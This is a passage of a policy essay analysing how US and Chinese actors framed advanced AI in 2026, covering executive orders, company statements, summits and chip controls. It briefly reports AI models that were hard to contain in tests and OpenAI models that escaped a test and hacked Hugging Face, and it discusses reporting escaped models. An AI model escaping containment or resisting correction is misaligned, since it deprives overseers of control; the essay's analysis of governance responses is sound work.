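Defenders of Aschenbrenner's position can answer that the rivalry would exist whatever he wrote. Washington was restricting China's access to chips two years before his essays. If officials are going to compete anyway, it is better that they understand the danger, and only people who speak the language of national security may be able to explain it to them. These people might at least persuade governments to protect the laboratories better against theft. That would help under either framing, because a thief who stole a dangerous model might run it without precautions.

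They can also argue that a lead buys time. Aschenbrenner imagines that the United States might need to stop for six months, just as its AI was improving fastest, to make sure it was safe. With a two-year lead, it could do so and still be 18 months ahead, but with a two-month lead it would fall four months behind, so it probably wouldn't stop. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, which gives this argument some theoretical support.

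A pause has little political support. No government took up the one proposed in 2023, and a pause that covered only American companies would not restrain Chinese companies. If the realistic choice is between a careful leader in AI and a careless one, refusing to help the careful one could make everybody less safe.

That last argument leaves out measures governments can take without a global pause or a crash programme, such as requiring tests, incident reports and better security. Futerman thinks a national race would damage these modest measures because officials would start to see them as delays. The 2025 plan gives this view some support because it describes regulation mainly as an obstacle to winning, but it also kept a good deal of testing.

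The argument that a lead provides time is the best of the three, but it assumes that a government will choose to give up part of its lead after years of telling itself that every month counts.

### Have governments spent a lead on caution?

The Manhattan Project is the closest precedent. In late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos because the original reason for the work was gone, but almost nobody followed him. Robert Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered.

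The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan, which gave its leaders another use for the bomb, and because they did not think a delay would make it safer to build. Still, they had found a new reason to hurry before they needed to reconsider the old one.

The United States also had a lead over the Soviet Union after 1945, and it used part of that lead to pursue the Baruch Plan, though it kept building bombs during the talks. The lead was shorter than officials believed. The CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Spying helped Moscow catch up. Hatz reports Toby Ord's argument from this history that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key AI ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving very little time for work on safety.

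Officials made the opposite mistake over the missile gap of the late 1950s. American politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that it had perhaps four ready, while the United States had dozens. The Kennedy administration still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though it refused the air force's requests for more, and in 1963 it agreed with Moscow to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. So a country that is ahead can accept some restraint. But both sides kept testing underground, and the larger agreements of 1972 came after the American lead had mostly gone.

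These mistakes matter because a government decides whether it can safely pause based on the lead it thinks it has. Suppose the United States is two years ahead, but its intelligence agencies can determine only that the lead is between zero and two years, with every value equally likely. A six-month delay would then appear to carry a one in four chance of letting China overtake. Officials who believed that coming second meant subjugation would rarely take that chance, even though they could have paused for six months without losing the lead.

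Aschenbrenner's plan for ending the race has a similar problem. Once the United States is clearly going to win, he would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for accepting limits. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as proof that this works. But Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. The closer parallel is the Baruch Plan, which Moscow distrusted because it came from the country in the lead. China would also expect the offer, and would have good reason to try to stop the American project before the United States could make it.

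### Did the warnings cause the race?

Race language was common well before the warning letters of 2023, so the letters can't have caused it. Beijing's plan to lead in AI and Putin's remark about ruling the world both date from 2017. In the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the executive director described the commission's mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. The chip controls of October 2022 came a month before ChatGPT.

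The warnings may have changed what the race was for. The earlier plans were about drones, surveillance and industry, but in 2024 the China commission wanted a single machine better than people at everything. That idea came from the same small group of researchers and companies that had been warning about it. Aschenbrenner's essays appeared four months before the commission finished its report, and their proposal looks similar to the commission's. But OpenAI had been telling investors and the public for years that it meant to build artificial general intelligence, so a commissioner could have picked up the idea from using ChatGPT and reading a newspaper.

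The official texts of 2025 are also evidence that the warnings had no large effect on American policy. Vance mocked the warnings, and the plan left them out. If they had been driving policy, the White House would probably have used them, since a threat to human survival is an even better reason for a crash programme than a trade rivalry. Advisers, researchers and company heads seem to have done most of the co-opting, while the administration was content with older reasons for beating China.

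The warnings could still have influenced officials in private. Historians can compare Nixon's speech announcing his decision on biological weapons with the secret papers from the month before. The equivalent papers on AI would show whether anyone in the White House argued that the United States must build superintelligence first because it is so dangerous, but they will probably stay closed for decades.

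## Who shapes the framing inside the United States and China

Most of what officials say to each other about AI is still secret, but one White House dispute became public in the spring of 2026. Donald Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May under which the government would test the most powerful AI models before release. He called off the ceremony, then signed a weaker version on 2 June. Neither the president nor the balance of power with China had changed in between. The main difference seems to have been which advisers had reached him, so the episode is a fair test of Sears's second condition, the power and interests of domestic actors.

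### The executive order of June 2026

The May draft required a 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web. AI companies and their investors had an obvious interest in stopping it, since three months is a long time in their business, and they had direct access to the president. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says the order's delay reportedly followed calls to Trump from David Sacks, an investor who had been his AI adviser, and other technology leaders. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump's own explanation, that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

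Three senior officials then revived the order: Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, describes the signing as a victory for them over Sacks. The victory was limited, because the order allows companies to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release but does not require them to. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the text also expressly rules out any licensing scheme. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, still called the order a mistake, because he thought officials were creating the means for licensing.

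Domestic actors decided how much testing there would be, as Sears's condition would lead one to expect, but both sides used the national framing. Sacks's side worried about losing the lead, while the officials who wanted testing worried about cyberattacks. The order's opening, quoted in Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), refers to making "our Nation stronger" and to new national security considerations. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone on either side argued from a danger to humanity.

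### Agencies, Congress and campaigners

The National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, benefited from the order. It will run the classified tests of what models can do, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). It was also reportedly using Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, for offensive cyber operations, possibly with the company's staff working at the agency. The agency therefore wants to see dangerous models early, so that it can defend against them and use them. It has permanent access to the president and little reason to ask whether anyone should build such models.

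The order also leaves a gap around internal use, because its 30 days come before a model's release. This gap matters more under the humanity framing than under the national one. Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. Someone who fears that AI will escape its makers would worry about that month at least as much as about what customers do later.

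Congress can pass binding rules, which makes it the most important audience after the president. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft bill under which outside auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. In return, the bill would bar states from regulating model development for three years. The publication Transformer considered it the best AI safety bill yet but expected it to fail. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, and many safety groups opposed the limits on the states. The main obstacle was domestic politics rather than rivalry with China.

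The national framing took another form in Congress, where the House Energy and Commerce Committee suspected China of stirring up opposition to data centres in the United States and asked the White House to investigate. But only 26 per cent of Americans supported building AI data centres, the lowest share among 15 large economies in one survey, so opponents had little need for encouragement from abroad. They were also making gains in the states. New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres, which would slow AI a little, whatever the lawmakers' reasons.

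Campaigners who warn of extinction have had the least access and made the largest demand. Many scientists and well-known people from politics and business signed their October 2025 statement, which called for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence. The one-sentence warning of 2023 had not proposed any such extraordinary measure. The 2025 statement failed as an appeal to the American government, whose main response to advanced AI in the following year was the voluntary order.

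The campaigners have since put more effort into elections. Hyams (2026) argued in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, before a September meeting of the two presidents, that their countries should make AI safety a shared priority. Hyams sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). On the other side, Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most regulation, was caught running fake social media accounts, including one that posed as a violent anti-AI activist. According to Nonzero, a foreign policy newsletter, companies and lobbyists respond to any proposal that would slow AI even slightly by saying it would endanger the lead over China.

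### The divided AI companies

AI companies are partly on both sides. They profit from building the technology and have better access to officials than any campaigner, but in 2026 several of their leaders asked for ways to slow its development.

Anthropic went first, saying in June that the world should be able to choose to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, according to Transformer. Its reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. It accepted that this had not happened yet, but thought it might come before most institutions were ready. At about the same time, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around $900 billion. Future shareholders would lose a lot from a pause, which makes the call somewhat more credible than the same words from a charity. But Anthropic called only for the option to pause,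 which would cost shareholders nothing unless it was used.

About 1,337 employees of the main Western AI companies then signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reproduces it in full in *Import AI 467* and lists among the signatories the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, along with chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is not a neutral reporter. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the trust dilemma. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace of automated AI research.

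The request was cautious, since the signatories asked for the means to slow down but left open whether anyone should. Sears would probably not have counted it as a demand for extraordinary action, because governments routinely fund research on monitoring. It may still be more useful than a bolder demand, because no government will agree to a pause it cannot verify. The request also presented the humanity framing to a national audience in a form that an official who distrusts China could accept.

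On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further and called on the industry to slow down. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, a rare event, but calls the slogan "pace the frontier" incredibly hollow. In the newsletter article *U.S. "AI Doomsday*, Zhou (2026) notes that hardware companies publicly rejected the warnings. These companies have an interest in doing so, since they sell fewer chips if the laboratories train fewer models.

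Employees shared the fear that executives had expressed publicly. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep such models for internal use only, which would take them outside the reviews that the June order set up. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

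Six days later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that the laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This proposal comes closer to an extraordinary measure than any other company's, because it could mean stopping the development of more capable AI.

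It needs a way to measure ability, and they suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's scores and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes models more capable in ways the score does not measure. His objection is technical, but like the quarrel over inspection in 1946, it leaves two parties who both say they want restraint unable to have it until they agree on what to measure.

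How much OpenAI wants outside control is also unclear. Brockman had donated to Leading the Future. In a policy paper that June, OpenAI wanted mandatory government evaluations of the most capable models, but did not want the government to "approve or block deployments". Altman and Brockman may have changed their minds between June and November, as the models got stronger. Or they may prefer limits that companies set among themselves. Either way, the proposal was addressed to laboratories, and only governments can make a rival country's laboratories join.

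### Scientists, ministries and companies in China

Chinese scientists have been warning about AI's threat to humanity for longer than most Americans realise. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) dates public concern among elite researchers to about 2020. In 2021 Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on how a self-improving system could set off an "intelligence explosion" and far surpass human ability. In 2025 a group of senior figures founded the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call this a pivotal moment in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, but note that the association still faced substantial obstacles at home. It is the scientists' clearest success, though getting a ministry to restrain a company would be much harder.

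They also have access to the Party's newspapers. In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's own newspaper, published an interview with Zeng Yi, the scientist who in 2023 had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. In the interview, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence", Peng and Zeng), the newspaper's commentator asks why so many people had signed the October 2025 statement, whose campaigners had got very little from Washington. He also asks whether superintelligence might turn out well in the end, as earlier technologies had. Zeng answers that it is unlike any earlier tool, and that a small mismatch between its goals and human values could become catastrophic as its abilities grow.

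On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six dangers from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The referent object here is the Party's rule, which fits neither of Sears's two framings well. A government that fears losing control over society might restrain AI even if it cared little about humanity and thought it was winning the race. So far, though, Beijing has rejected American calls to slow down, and Thorbecke (2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*) says it sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

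The economic planning agency wants growth but is also responsible for keeping it orderly. On 3 November it said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such regulation counts as normal politics, much like the European Union's AI Act. The laws could still matter more than any essay, because companies have to obey them.

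Chinese AI companies mostly talk about catching up and about useful products. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a review of Chinese statements, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they are pursuing the self-improvement that frightens their American counterparts without expecting it to go very far. Beijing's refusal to slow down suits these companies, but there is no good public evidence that they caused it.

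### What the *Qiushi* essay shows

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, printed Qing's (2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

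In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the journal's website published a commentary on whether AI could threaten human survival, Zhong's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It attributed that fear to Elon Musk and presented Yann LeCun's doubts alongside the warnings. The November article, in the printed journal, gave the warning in its author's own voice. Eleven days later the website republished that passage as a separate article, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so it was probably not a mistake.

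Publication in *Qiushi* shows that a Party member can now give this warning without contradicting the Party, but not that the leadership believes it. It makes it easier for officials and scientists to raise the subject, and harder for anyone to dismiss it as a foreign idea. The byline gives a name but no office, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. The warning goes further than official policy, while the essay's recommendations are much closer to it. One sentence, on laws, monitoring and emergency response, follows almost word for word a passage from Xi Jinping's July speech, translated in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

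The remedies are also far too small for the danger. Qing proposes that countries build trust by starting with low-sensitivity subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. This might be a sensible way to start talks between governments that distrust each other, but nobody who expected models to escape human control soon would start there. Qing also doesn't call for slowing development.

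The essay also contains both of Sears's framings. Its warning is a securitizing move on behalf of humanity, but a few paragraphs later Qing condemns securitizing on behalf of a nation. Qing accuses certain countries, plainly meaning the United States, of treating everything about AI as a security matter and of using export controls to split the world's supply chains. An American official could read the essay as an offer to cooperate or as a case for lifting the chip controls, and it may well be both.

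### Who can speak, and to whom

In the United States, almost anyone can make a securitizing move. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A researcher at a Chinese laboratory would risk much more by doing the same. But an American speaker faces many audiences. The president, Congress, state legislatures, voters and investors can each ignore the warning or block the remedy, and a few phone calls can undo months of work by officials, as they did in May.

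In China fewer people can speak publicly, and they mainly address the leadership. An editor has usually judged a warning acceptable before the public sees it, so a published warning already has a little of the acceptance that an American open letter lacks when it first appears. But scientists such as Zeng have no one else to appeal to if the leadership ignores them, because they cannot help elect a more sympathetic Politburo.

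Defeats in American arguments about AI are public, down to the names of the people who made the calls. Chinese officials who lose such arguments seldom leave a trace, so China's government looks more united than it probably is. American campaigners can add to this impression when they collect encouraging Chinese statements, as MIRI did, because their collections cannot include statements that officials chose not to publish.

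## American and Chinese leaders on superintelligence

Most of the advisers, companies and scientists who argued about AI in 2026 were ultimately trying to persuade Donald Trump or Xi Jinping. The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Their meetings bear on Sears's other two conditions, which are what leaders believe about the threat and how stable the balance of power is. Xi spoke more readily than Trump about keeping AI under control, but most of the strongest AI was in the United States.

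### The Washington summit

In May the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety. American and Chinese officials had met once before, in Geneva in 2024, and nothing had followed. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued the new talks as a way to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. That is a purely national reason for holding them. The rivalry also continued around the Beijing summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) mentions a memo in which Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI.

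Trump spent much of September playing down the danger. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he called fears about AI a hoax and told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins". On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology and reject any global mechanism to control it. Two days later, hours before he met Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!" *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) collects these remarks.

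In the same post Trump called the technology "super intelligence", his new name for all AI. He dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. When Trump's officials say "super intelligence", they may therefore mean a chatbot or a targeting system, so their use of the term isn't evidence that they worry about machines far more capable than people.

At the welcome ceremony on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes the day's remarks as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They then talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office. According to China's foreign ministry, Xi said the countries might compete over AI but could cooperate even more, and could jointly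 prevent its "misuse and abuse". The ministry also reported that Trump said "AI concerns the future of humanity".

The White House published the results late the next day in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the lines quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. They would hold the next exchange by November and create a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

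The two governments' accounts do not match well. Trump's remark about the future of humanity comes from the Chinese account, and the White House had not published one by the following morning. His claim that Beijing also wanted to leave AI alone is hard to reconcile with what Xi said in public that day. The White House announced that both countries would use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text calls the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts side by side.

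### Whether the dialogue has met

The White House wrote of the "next" exchange because the two sides had already held one. Their teams discussed AI at trade talks the weekend before the summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part and focused on the incident channel. People close to the Chinese negotiators told a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that time had been very short and that both sides planned to take up specific problems in November. Wallstreetcn reprinted the account's article in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue").

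It is unclear whether another session has taken place. Wallstreetcn reported that on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and that the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to another department. On 24 November Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, was already proposing subjects for later rounds, but a caption beside the article still described the next meeting as set for November. In press accounts up to then, neither government had named a date or a delegation.

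The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November may have been the promised exchange. The Korea Times had interpreted the September announcement that way, and Bessent said beforehand that the summit would "advance" the dialogue. If the meeting was that exchange, it produced little that anyone could check. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought there should be some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

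Bessent described a firmer result on television the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would be broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), which reproduces the report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, does not mention the agreement Bessent described. There, Xi calls for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

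### What the leaders thought was in danger

The table sorts the main statements by the questions that separate Sears's two framings. Where a speaker did not say what was in danger, the entry gives the most natural reading or leaves the question open.

| Statement | What is in danger | The threat | The remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump at the UN, 22 September | American progress in AI (implied) | Global controls | Encourage the technology |
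| Trump's post, 24 September | Not named | Not named | Leave AI alone and prosecute crimes |
| Trump in China's account, 24 September | The future of humanity | Not named | Dialogue and cooperation |
| Xi in Washington, 24 September | People's well-being (implied) | Misuse, and loss of human control | Dialogue and joint prevention |
| Xi in Shenzhen, 19 November | Not named | Security risks, and loss of human control | Communication and coordination |
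| Trump in Shenzhen, 19 November | American progress in AI (implied) | Heavy regulation | Undefined minimum guardrails |
| Bessent, 20 November | The United States (implied) | Military AI acting alone, and Chinese models used in cyberattacks | People in military decisions, and an American lead |

None of these statements is a full securitizing move on behalf of humanity. Xi came closest, but he asked only for talks, and Sears required a call for extraordinary action. Trump mostly used the national framing. Unusually, at the UN and again in Shenzhen, he treated rules on AI as a danger whether or not a rival wrote them.

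Trump's beliefs seem less settled than his policy. In about two months, he went from calling the fears a hoax to accepting some guardrails, and during that time several company heads asked for a slower pace. But in Shenzhen he also said he would not allow strong regulation. If he came to fear superintelligence, American policy could change quickly, since the June testing order shows how much depends on whom he listens to.

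Xi has been more consistent, but that doesn't prove he believes what he says. China gives up nothing by calling for human control, and doing so pleases countries that worry about AI and makes Washington look reckless. The phrase also suits a government that wants to keep every powerful technology under the Party's control. The *Qiushi* essay shows that the Party now lets people write about human extinction, but Xi did not go that far at either summit.

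"Human control" can also mean different things. In the military agreement that Bessent described, it means that an officer must approve an attack. To people who fear superintelligence, it means that developers can correct or stop an AI system even if it resists. A government could require an officer to approve every attack and still train an AI that nobody could control.

Misuse is a different problem, because a terrorist group that used AI to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid could harm both the United States and China, and neither would gain from the other's loss. The two countries can warn each other about such groups while they build the strongest AI they can. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rested on a similar common interest.

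The race game described earlier shows why this kind of cooperation need not lead to restraint. If sharing warnings about criminals is worth 5 to each government whatever it does about superintelligence, every payoff rises by 5. At the lower level of danger, racing against a restrained rival is then worth 13 instead of 8, and holding back is worth 5 instead of 0. Racing is still better by 8, and both governments still race even though sharing warnings has made them safer.

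An incident channel could do more than that if governments used it to report their own failures, though officials would much rather hide them. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent's hope that the dialogue would also let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A government that learned of repeated escapes in the other country's laboratories might raise its estimate of the danger, and in the game a high enough estimate makes each side willing to hold back if the other does.

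### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had concentrated on chips shipped to China, but Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The new restrictions cover chips in those data centres too, according to AsiaOne, and Bessent said afterwards that remote access had been "curtailed".

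Bessent saw no conflict between the rule and the talks. He said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Ten days earlier he had described shared testing methods and warnings of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that these came with no commitment to slow down.

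The chip rule only partly fits the humanity framing. Fewer chips in China mean fewer developers who could build something uncontrollable, and officials who can track who uses advanced chips are closer to being able to verify a treaty. But Washington put no comparable limit on the computing power of American companies. If the technology were dangerous whoever controlled it, there would be reason to slow the leading country too, not only the one that was behind.

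Washington has not cut China off completely either. Bessent said Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence, but had ordered few because China was trying to build its own supply. America's mix of restrictions and trade is ordinary behaviour for a rival, as is China's effort to depend less on American goodwill. The rule came amid a spying scandal at Nvidia that had led to its chief executive's departure, so domestic pressure may have affected the timing.

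Beijing's actions do not match Xi's words much better. China has rejected calls to slow down, and it has not stopped any laboratory from building a more capable model on the grounds that it could endanger humanity. The chip rule costs American companies sales and puts some strain on relations with Beijing, while the dialogue has so far required no sacrifice from either side. The rule is clearer evidence of what Washington was willing to make sacrifices for than anything else either government did that autumn.

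### How large the American lead is

America's lead is clearest in chips. Bessent thinks China's own chips are probably "many years behind". That may be true, but we can't infer from it how far behind China's AI will be, because Chinese companies have used American chips abroad and learned to do more with less computing power. Their best models are only months behind the American ones.

A lead affects how much each side would gain from mutual limits. In the race game, each government had an even chance of winning if both raced. At the lower level of danger, that made a race worth −32 to each, against 0 if both held back. If the United States instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, with everything else the same, the race would be worth about −5 to Washington and −59 to Beijing. Both would still be better off if neither raced, but Beijing would gain nearly twelve times as much from restraint.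 Washington would prefer the race if its chance of winning rose above about 97 per cent.

This may be partly why Xi sounds more interested in limits than Trump does. The calculation doesn't require Xi to care more about humanity. Either government might still break an agreement, since each could do better by racing while the other held back.

The form of the limit also matters. If everyone stopped training stronger models now, the United States would stay ahead, and China might distrust the halt as the Soviet Union distrusted the Baruch Plan. If the two governments instead agreed on a ceiling somewhat above today's best models, China could catch up while American companies waited. The United States would probably prefer the halt and China the ceiling, even if both were equally afraid of models above that ceiling. Chinese leaders talk about control but have not proposed terms that would test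 their sincerity.

Nobody knows the size of the lead precisely, and this uncertainty could make governments either more or less willing to negotiate. If each expects to win, neither has much reason to negotiate. If both put their own chances at 75 per cent, for example, a race looks worth −15 to each, about half as bad as with even odds, though both estimates cannot be right. If each fears that it has only a 25 per cent chance, the race looks worth −49, and an agreement is much more attractive. But frightened governments may also be more suspicious, and in the game, suspicion that the rival is already racing is enough to start a race.

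The chip rule adds to the uncertainty because it may widen the American lead for a while, but it also gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. American officials know less about chips that no American company sells. This seems a poor time for restraint under Sears's condition about the distribution of power, because the United States is ahead but neither side treats its position as settled.

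### Consensus or talk

The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) reports that some analysts think the AI channel may matter more in the long run than the tariff truce. There is a reasonable case for this, since the two rivals have accepted that each might need a warning from the other about AI, and both leaders have spoken in favour of some safeguards. Officials who know each other and have agreed on terms could act much faster after a serious accident than officials who had never met. Early nuclear agreements also began with modest steps, such as the hotline Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, nine years before they limited their missiles.

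The less hopeful reading is that the two governments are managing a race they do not intend to end. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also "professed the value of AI for global competition", which makes it very hard for them to take aggressive action together. A hotline is worth having because it makes a race less likely to end in an accidental war, but the one between the United States and the Soviet Union did not stop them from building thousands more warheads.

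The evidence up to early December favours this second reading but does not rule out the first. Great-power consensus requires Trump and Xi to put the danger to humanity above their rivalry, and they have not done so. In September they agreed to discuss the risks, and in November the United States tightened the chip controls three days before the two leaders met again.

The details of the incident channel would be better evidence than further meetings, which governments would hold on either reading. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would require a warning or what the warning would contain. In mid-November it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds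 Remain Unclear* (2026).

The Chinese proposals for November were fairly specific. The article on Wallstreetcn called for the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control, how quickly a government must report an escaped model, what it must share, and what happens if it does not. Under rules like these, Washington and Beijing would have to reveal their own failures to a rival. The escape of OpenAI's models in July would be a good test of such rules, but a channel that covered only attacks by criminals would exclude it.

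Abiri suggests that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a system. This would be an even harder test, because American and Chinese companies would have to accept the same duties. The strongest evidence of consensus would be a limit that reduced the United States' lead or let inspectors into Chinese data centres, but neither government has offered one.

A breakdown in trade relations would also help show how much the two governments value the AI dialogue. The American treasury secretary has so far overseen the AI talks alongside the trade talks, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If the truce collapsed and the two sides kept exchanging warnings about their models, that would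 suggest they valued the warnings for their own sake. If the AI talks ended with the truce, they were probably part of the trade bargain.

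## When the framing of humanity prevails

Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on little more than talks about AI, but great powers have sometimes given up dangerous things together. The table compares three agreements with two failures and with AI. Its ratings are rough judgements of the great powers' position when they had to decide. For example, non-proliferation is rated "low" for value forgone because Washington and Moscow gave up little, although the treaty required much more of countries that had considered building a bomb, such as Sweden.

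| Case | Military or economic value forgone | Substitute | Ease of checking | Expert agreement | Domestic opponents | Balance between the powers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Very high (military) | None | Hard | Wide on the danger, less on timing | Fairly strong in Washington, unclear in Moscow | American monopoly, soon to end | Failure |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for Washington, higher for Moscow | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Wide | Weak in Washington, unclear in Moscow | Rough parity | Agreement, then secret Soviet violation |
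| Ozone, 1987 | Modest (economic) | Yes, within a few years | Fairly easy | Wide, but incomplete | Moderate, then weak | Rough parity, hardly relevant | Success |
| Non-proliferation, 1968 | Low for the superpowers | Alliances, and their own arsenals | Moderate | Wide | Moderate | Close to parity | Partial success |
| Climate, since 1992 | Very high (economic) | Expensive at first, much cheaper now | Fairly easy | Very wide | Strong | American dominance, then growing rivalry | Failure so far |
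| AI, 2026 | Probably very high (both), but unknown for superintelligence | Partial, and unknown for military uses | Hard, and unknown for small projects | Divided on how likely a catastrophe is | Strong in the United States, unknown in China | American lead of unknown size | No limits yet |

### What the agreements have in common

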